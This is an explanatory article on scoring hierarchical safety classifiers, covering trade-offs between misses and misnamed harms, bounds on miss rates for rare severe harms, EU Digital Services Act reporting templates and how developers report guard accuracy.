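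Both approaches made mistakes milder, but strong versions also made them more common. These are the results on the collection with 608 categories:

| Training loss | Wrong labels | Height per mistake | Height per image |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cross-entropy | 31.6% | 6.97 | 2.20 |
| Hierarchical cross-entropy, α = 0.2 | 32.3% | 6.87 | 2.22 |
| Hierarchical cross-entropy, α = 0.5 | 37.2% | 6.58 | 2.45 |
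| Soft labels, β = 30 | 31.7% | 6.98 | 2.21 |
| Soft labels, β = 5 | 37.3% | 6.62 | 2.47 |

The results on the species images were more encouraging. With mild settings, both losses kept the error rate at 44.0% and lowered the average height per mistake from 2.43 to about 2.34. A stronger soft-label setting lowered the average height to 2.10 but raised the error rate to 55.5%.

Bertinetto and colleagues also shuffled the categories in the tree at random and retrained the models. The hierarchical scores became much worse, so a model can't easily learn to treat categories as close when they look nothing alike. This could be a problem for a safety team that groups harms by severity. Child exploitation and weapon instructions may both need an urgent response, but messages about them have little in common for a model to learn from.

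Later work suggests that accuracy doesn't have to suffer. In *Hier-COS*, Sani and Anand (2025) built a classifier in which every category at every level has its own direction in the model's internal space, so related labels share some of their directions. On four image collections, it beat earlier methods on the hierarchical scores, and on plain accuracy in all but one case. They also found that a common measure of progress, the average height over a model's top 20 guesses, is flawed because it ignores the order of the guesses. In their example, the best and worst possible orders both scored 2.06.

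Training on a hierarchy may also help a classifier detect categories that were missing from its training data. Sergin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Image-based Novel Fault Detection with Deep Learning Classifiers using Hierarchical Labels*, used soft labels to train a model on photographs of defects in rolled steel. The soft labels, combined with a new score for how well an image fits the known hierarchy, made the model better at detecting types of defect it had not been trained on. The problem is similar for a safety classifier when people invent new kinds of abuse, though steel defects are only loosely comparable.

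Changing the decision rule can help more than changing the training loss. Plaud and colleagues trained the same network on the species images with different losses and measured the average tree distance with two rules:

| Training loss | Likeliest leaf | 0.5 rule |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cross-entropy | 1.95 | 1.63 |
| Hierarchical cross-entropy, α = 0.1 | 1.88 | 1.58 |
| Hierarchical cross-entropy, α = 0.6 | 2.42 | 1.96 |
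| Soft labels | 1.94 | 1.68 |

Training with the best hierarchical loss lowered the distance by 0.07 when the classifier chose the most likely leaf, while using the better decision rule with the ordinary model lowered it by 0.32. A developer can also change the rule in an afternoon, and change it back if the service later weighs errors differently.

### A staged classifier for hate speech

There is less direct evidence on harmful text. In *HierSentNet*, Alve, Naznin and colleagues (2024) tested whether splitting the decision into stages helps. This approach builds the hierarchy into the order of the decisions and leaves the loss unchanged. They used 24,783 tweets, of which 19,190 were offensive, 1,430 hateful and the rest neither. Most of their models were simple ones based on short sequences of words and characters.

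Their staged classifier first separated out offensive tweets, then divided the rest into hateful and neither. It did worse than a flat classifier that chose among all three labels at once. With extra weight on the rare classes during training, macro-F1 fell by 1.1 points for one type of model and 1.5 for another.

The classifier found as many hateful tweets as before, but the number of harmless tweets it labelled hateful rose from 23 to 48 across five test sets. Its second stage was trained without offensive tweets, so it could only label those the first stage missed as hateful or harmless, and no later step could correct the mistake. The first stage had also grouped hateful tweets with harmless ones, although the two have little in common.

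A more natural order did better. The classifier first separated abusive tweets from harmless ones, then hateful tweets from merely offensive ones. It matched the flat version for one type of model and scored 0.8 points lower for the other. Guards that first label content "unsafe" and then name the harm follow this order. The result gives no reason to expect the order itself to improve accuracy, although large language models may behave differently from the simple models in this test.

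Weighting rare classes had a much larger effect than the stages. For one flat model, it raised the share of hateful tweets found from 27% to 49%, while precision for hate fell from 55% to 41%. Lowering the threshold for hate would have a similar effect. Weighting also made the models' probabilities less accurate, so a threshold of 0.1 would no longer have meant a 10% chance of hate. Alve and colleagues restored the calibration with temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by one number before turning them into probabilities.

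## How far does reported safety move when the score changes?

A developer could truthfully report that classifier A recognizes 95% of harmful messages, or that it names the harm correctly in only 60% of them. The table gives the results for A and B on 18 scores. The first six don't use the tree, so they are the same under Tree 1 and Tree 2.

| Score | A, Tree 1 | B, Tree 1 | A, Tree 2 | B, Tree 2 | Ahead, Tree 1 / Tree 2 |
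|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Recall, safe or harmful | 95.0% | 80.0% | 95.0% | 80.0% | A / A |
| F1, safe or harmful | 88.4% | 80.0% | 88.4% | 80.0% | A / A |
| Exact-label accuracy, all messages | 88.0% | 92.0% | 88.0% | 92.0% | B / B |
| Exact-label accuracy, harmful messages | 60.0% | 80.0% | 60.0% | 80.0% | B / B |
| Micro category F1, harmful messages | 61.5% | 88.9% | 61.5% | 88.9% | B / B |
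| Category accuracy among caught harms | 63.2% | 100% | 63.2% | 100% | B / B |
| Hierarchical recall, harmful messages | 81.7% | 80.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% | A / B |
| Hierarchical F-score, summed | 87.4% | 88.6% | 87.2% | 90.0% | B / B |
| Hierarchical F-score, averaged by message | 92.3% | 92.0% | 91.0% | 92.0% | A / B |
| F-score weighted by information | 83.4% | 83.1% | 81.7% | 83.1% | A / B |
| Lowest-common-ancestor F-score | 93.0% | 94.7% | 93.3% | 95.2% | B / B |
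| ICM, average per message | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.61 | A / B |
| Xu and colleagues' score | 91.0% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 93.0% | B / B |
| Scoring tree with a fixed score for misses | 93.0% | 92.0% | 92.0% | 92.0% | A / tie |
| Tree distance, total | 360 | 320 | 310 | 240 | B / B |
| Height, total | 230 | 240 | 180 | 160 | A / B |
| H-loss with equal costs, total | 240 | 160 | 240 | 160 | B / B |
| H-loss with divided costs, total | 63 | 80 | 45 | 40 | A / B |

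The last four rows are losses, so lower is better. ICM and the information-weighted F-score assume that the six harms are equally common.

Each classifier leads on nine scores under Tree 1, but under Tree 2, A leads only on the two scores for telling safe from harmful. The count means little, since adding a few similar scores would change it. Still, under Tree 1, the developer of either classifier could easily find a respectable score on which their classifier leads and put it in a headline.

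A has a clearly better F1 for safe or harmful, but that score doesn't count misnamed harms, and A misnames more than a third of the harms it catches. B has better exact-label accuracy, with 80 errors to A's 120, but accuracy counts all errors equally, and B lets through four times as many harmful messages. The hierarchical F-score averaged by message is nearly the same for both, at 92.3% and 92.0%, though few services would be indifferent between them.

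Accuracy at each level of the tree is more informative. These are the shares of the 200 harmful messages that each classifier got right under Tree 1:

| Level | A | B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Recognized as harmful | 95.0% | 80.0% |
| Right branch | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| Right leaf | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| Average of the three | 81.7% | 80.0% |

The average equals hierarchical recall. Publishing the three figures instead of the average alone adds two numbers to the report and shows that A often picks the wrong leaf but rarely the wrong branch.

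A system can be accurate at the upper levels and still make a serious error lower down. *Constraint-Aware Hierarchical Search for Regulation-Driven Fine-Grained Classification* (Wang, Tan and Chen, 2026) gives an example from customs codes. A plug-in hybrid car belongs under 8703.60, but a system may choose 8703.40, the code for hybrids that can't be charged from a socket. The first four digits are right, but the difference in the last two can change the legal consequences.

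### Rankings in a text classification contest

A and B are invented to disagree, so they can't show how often the choice of score changes a ranking in practice. Kosmopoulos and colleagues tested this on entries to the 2011 and 2012 rounds of a text classification contest. The systems sorted web pages and encyclopedia abstracts into hierarchies ranging from 27,875 to 325,056 categories.

The researchers ranked the systems by flat accuracy and by several hierarchical measures, then compared the rankings with Kendall's rank correlation. This is the share of system pairs that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1 and exactly reversed rankings score −1.

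One of the measures, a graph-distance error, adds up the distances between paired labels and charges a fixed maximum for any label left over. These are the correlations with flat accuracy:

| Dataset and year | Systems | Hierarchical F-score | Lowest-common-ancestor F-score | Graph-distance error | Symmetric difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Web directory, 2011 | 15 | 0.842 | 0.867 | 0.829 | 0.790 |
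| Smaller encyclopedia set, 2011 | 7 | 0.905 | 0.905 | −0.143 | −0.143 |
| Smaller encyclopedia set, 2012 | 17 | 0.765 | 0.794 | 0.662 | 0.485 |
| Larger encyclopedia set, 2011 | 5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |

The web directory was a tree, and most of its pages had a single label, so the measures largely agreed. Even so, the system with the highest accuracy came third on the hierarchical F-score, though the top three differed by at most 0.2 percentage points in accuracy.

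On the smaller encyclopedia set in 2011, the most accurate system came fifth by graph-distance error, and the fifth most accurate came first. Articles averaged 1.86 true labels. The most accurate system returned 2.04 per article, and the one with the lowest distance error returned only 1.11. Like the symmetric difference, the distance error gives no credit for correct labels, so a system that predicted few labels did well.

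The negative correlation is based on only seven systems, which form 21 pairs. The two measures put nine pairs in the same order and 12 in opposite orders, so the correlation would have been positive if two more pairs had been in the same order. The next year, with 17 systems, the correlation was 0.662.

One entry in 2012 returned 10.6 labels per article because it listed every category on the path from the root to its chosen leaf. It ranked last of the 17 by accuracy, at 4.7%, but sixth on the hierarchical F-score, at 0.668. The system just below it on the F-score scored 0.666 and had an accuracy of 38.5%. The entry was a fairly good classifier, and its accuracy was low mostly because the extra labels were general categories that the leaf already implied.

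Kosmopoulos and colleagues conclude that flat measures are often misleading about which system is better. The changes in rank don't prove this, because they show only that the measures give different results. The argument against flat measures depends on cases the researchers constructed, where one mistake is plainly worse than another.

The exact correlations probably don't apply to today's safety classifiers. The contest systems are more than a decade old, and their hierarchies had no "Safe" category, so none of them could balance misses against wrong category names as A and B do. Much of the disagreement came from the number of labels each system returned, which matters less for a guard that gives one answer per message. But the results show that it is risky to trust a close ranking on one score, even with tens of thousands of test items.

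### Rare and severe harms

Every score in the first table can hide a complete failure on a rare harm. Classifier A missed 10 harmful messages. If the test contained exactly 10 child exploitation messages, A could have missed all of them and still had 95% recall in separating harmful messages from safe ones. Listing the miss rate for each severe harm would reveal the failure.

A good result on so few messages is weak evidence, however. Suppose a guard catches all 10. If its true miss rate is m, the chance of catching all n messages in a test is (1 − m)ⁿ. The largest miss rate that would still give a perfect result at least 5% of the time is:

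upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a guard makes no errors on 10 child exploitation messages, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is about 26%. A guard that misses a quarter of such messages would pass this test without an error about once in 18 attempts.

| Test messages, none missed | The true miss rate could still be |
|---:|---:|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
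| 1,000 | 0.3% |

One miss among 10 messages raises the limit to about 39%. If a guard caught all 70 GuardZoo conversations labeled only as child abuse, the limit would be about 4%.

A test with many categories is also more likely to show perfect results on some of them by luck. If a guard misses 10% of every harm and the test has 20 harms with 10 messages each, it will probably show no misses on about seven of them. A developer who advertised those seven as solved would be wrong about all of them.

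These limits assume that the test messages are an independent sample of what the service will receive. Ten rewordings of one prompt provide less information than 10 unrelated prompts, so the true uncertainty is often larger. For the rarest harms, evaluators may never find enough messages to show that a guard is reliable. They can still publish the count and the upper limit so that readers don't mistake zero misses for a miss rate of zero.

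### The share of harmful messages in the test

The mix of messages can move an overall score further than the choice between A and B. Both classifiers flag 5% of safe messages. Suppose that rate, their miss rates and their accuracy at naming harms all stay fixed while the share of harmful messages changes:

| Harmful share | A, F1 for safe or harmful | B, F1 for safe or harmful | A, exact-label accuracy | B, exact-label accuracy | Everything labelled "Safe", accuracy |
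|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 95.0% | 86.5% | 77.5% | 87.5% | 50.0% |
| 20% | 88.4% | 80.0% | 88.0% | 92.0% | 80.0% |
| 2% | 43.2% | 37.6% | 94.3% | 94.7% | 98.0% |

A's F1 falls from 95.0% to 43.2% although A hasn't changed. Its exact-label accuracy rises because A labels safe messages correctly more often than harmful ones, and safe messages make up most of the last test. When only 2% of messages are harmful, a program that never flags anything has the highest accuracy.

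The miss rate and the false-alarm rate avoid this problem because each uses only one group of messages, harmful or harmless. A service can combine them with the share of harmful messages in its own traffic to estimate how many flags it will get and how many will be correct. The rates can still change if real messages are harder to classify than the test messages, which is one reason to test on live traffic too. OpenAI's model card for its CSAM classifier, for instance, has separate sections for offline and online evaluation.

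### A reporting format, filled in for A

A useful report starts with the confusion matrix, since a reader can calculate most other scores from it. The earlier counts for A don't show which harms it confused, so the matrix below shows one possible breakdown. Rows are true labels and columns are A's answers.

| True label | Safe | threats | weapon instructions | adult content | child exploitation | encouragement | method information |
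|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Safe | 760 | 12 | 3 | 14 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| threats | 4 | 36 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| weapon instructions | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| adult content | 4 | 0 | 0 | 36 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| child exploitation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| encouragement | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 15 |
| method information | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 14 |

A short summary can then sit above the matrix:

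| Item | Result for A |
|---|---|
| Test set | 1,000 messages, 200 of them harmful |
| Miss rate | 10 of 200, or 5.0% (2.7% to 9.0%) |
| False-alarm rate | 40 of 800, or 5.0% (3.7% to 6.7%) |
| Right leaf among caught harms | 120 of 190, or 63.2% (56.1% to 69.7%) |
| Right branch among caught harms | 180 of 190, or 94.7% (90.6% to 97.1%) |
| Weapon instructions labelled "Safe" | 0 of 10 (at most 25.9%) |
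| Child exploitation labelled "Safe" | 0 of 40 (at most 7.2%) |
| Child exploitation the service would deliver | 30 of 40, or 75% |
| Taxonomy | Tree 1, one leaf or "Safe" per message |
| Costs, where a miss is 1 | Sibling confusion 0.45 on average, wrong-branch confusion 0.9 |
| Total cost, leaving out false alarms | 46, against 40 for B |
| Break-even cost of a sibling confusion | 0.375 |

The ranges in the first rows are 95% intervals, and "at most" marks the one-sided limit from the formula above.

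The two rows on child exploitation show why a miss rate isn't enough for severe harms. Classifier A never labelled child exploitation "Safe", so its miss rate for that harm is zero. But it labelled 30 of the 40 messages "adult content", so the invented service would deliver them. A report should also state how often the service's rules would have let a severe harm through.

In the cost row, the same rules count each of the 30 child exploitation errors as 0.9 of a miss and each of the 30 self-harm errors as zero, so the average is 0.45. This is above the break-even cost, so B is the better choice. A service that handled all sexual content as possible child exploitation would set a much lower cost and probably choose A.

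A real report would also need to state the threshold at which the guard flags a message, because a different threshold would change nearly every row. It should describe how people assigned the true labels and how often they agreed. The full matrix is unwieldy for a guard with 75 labels, but its developer could publish it as a data file and print only the most common confusions and those involving severe harms.

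### What developers report

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of a new monitoring method, separates overall detection from detection of serious cases. Anthropic adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and gives a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation.

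On the model Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Reporting both figures is much better than reporting either alone, because the 78% could make the method seem too weak to rely on, and the 94% would leave out the less urgent cases it missed. For example, if a fifth of the conversations flagged by the classifier were high-priority, self-assessment would have caught about 74% of the rest.

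Both percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so a harmful conversation that both systems miss doesn't lower either figure. Self-assessment can also be marked wrong for correctly flagging a conversation that the stronger classifier missed. Zhang and colleagues report that since June the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. The percentages also don't show how often Claude named the right kind of harm, which matters if that answer decides who reviews the conversation.

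Hu and colleagues score safety, categories and routing separately, and report the number of records behind each figure. Their results for Jev-Guard show how much reported safety accuracy depends on the test set. The abstract gives a safety accuracy of 93.72%, measured on 7,033 cases. Accuracy is 97.29% on the content moderation cases in that set, but 85.20% on the paper's larger collection of content moderation records.

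Scores vary even more within a single field. In one test for security flaws, Jev-Guard judged 96.86% of individual pieces of code correctly. On 862 pieces from the same source arranged in pairs, it scored 50.00%, no better than guessing. On 107 records about the American health privacy law HIPAA, it scored 39.25%. Readers could not infer these weaknesses from the overall average, which was 91.78% across all 79,987 records with safety labels.

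### What EU law requires

Since February 2024, the EU's Digital Services Act has required online services, except most small companies, to publish reports on their content moderation at least once a year. The European Commission says these reports should include the accuracy and error rate of automated moderation.

The Digital Services Act doesn't define accuracy, and it leaves open which data a company should use and who decides the correct answers. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) point out in *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* that plain accuracy is unsuitable when one class is much larger than the other.

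Templates that became mandatory in July 2025 solve part of this problem. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) requires companies to report accuracy, precision and recall in separate rows for each type of moderation system, such as each classifier, and to explain their choice of indicator in a context column. The largest platforms must also break the figures down by official EU language. Other services must publish their first reports covering a full calendar year under the templates by the end of February 2027.

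The instructions for these rows don't specify whether the right action under the wrong harm category counts as correct. If A's operator scored only the safe-or-harmful decision, it could report an accuracy of 95.0%, a precision of 82.6% and a recall of 95.0%. If it required the exact label, accuracy would be 88.0%. B's accuracy would be 92.0% either way, so the scoring rule would determine which classifier ranks higher, and a reader might find that rule only in the context column.

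The instructions ask for recall "for automatically removed content", but recall depends on the harmful content that a classifier left online, so a company can't calculate it from removals. It would need people to check a sample of everything on the service.

The templates contain a nested list of illegal content, with numbered categories and lettered subcategories. Companies use it to count their moderation measures, but they don't have to report accuracy for each category. They may split accuracy by type of content, which here means image, audio, video or text.

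How much detail a company reports can therefore depend on how it builds its system. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), the company can run several classifiers at once, each detecting a particular type of harm. A row for each classifier would then also be a row for each type of harm. A company with a single classifier for all harms could fill in one set of rows and reveal much less. Anthropic adds that the format is "not always suitable for a service like Claude.ai".

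In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy calls the accuracy indicators that companies have published so far "essentially meaningless". He wants companies to publish precision, recall and prevalence (the share of content on a service that breaks its rules). He argues that the implementing regulation did not address the definitions of the metrics. The regulation does name precision and recall for automated systems, but he is right that it leaves much of the measurement to the companies.

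Counts of removals and appeals are a poor substitute, as Davy shows with figures from Meta. In late 2024, the company's actions against adult nudity and sexual activity roughly doubled in one quarter, to 66.6 million. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. This suggests that Meta removed more permitted content, though outsiders can't tell how much more because many people never appeal.

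### The case for a single number

A buyer who compares 20 guards can't study 20 confusion matrices, and a developer who tries several versions of a guard needs a rule for choosing among them. Long reports also make it easy to pick out favorable results, because almost every product will rank first on some measure. A single score fixed in advance prevents that and makes progress easier to follow from year to year.

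These are good reasons for a service to reduce the results to one number of its own, based on assumptions it chooses and can revise. If it knows its traffic and costs, it can multiply each cell of the confusion matrix by the matching cost, adjust for the share of harmful messages, and choose the guard with the lowest total.

Public benchmarks should also publish the matrix, so that users who weigh errors differently can each calculate their own total. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of tests someone built. Similarly, a guard's place at the top of a leaderboard means that it scored best on the tests someone built for that leaderboard.

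The miss rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, such as 1%, seems a reasonable way to sort a leaderboard, because it is easy to understand and doesn't depend on the taxonomy or the share of harmful messages. It doesn't count wrong category labels, so the leaderboard would need a second column for category accuracy and a third for severe harms. Readers could then sort by whichever column matters for their service.
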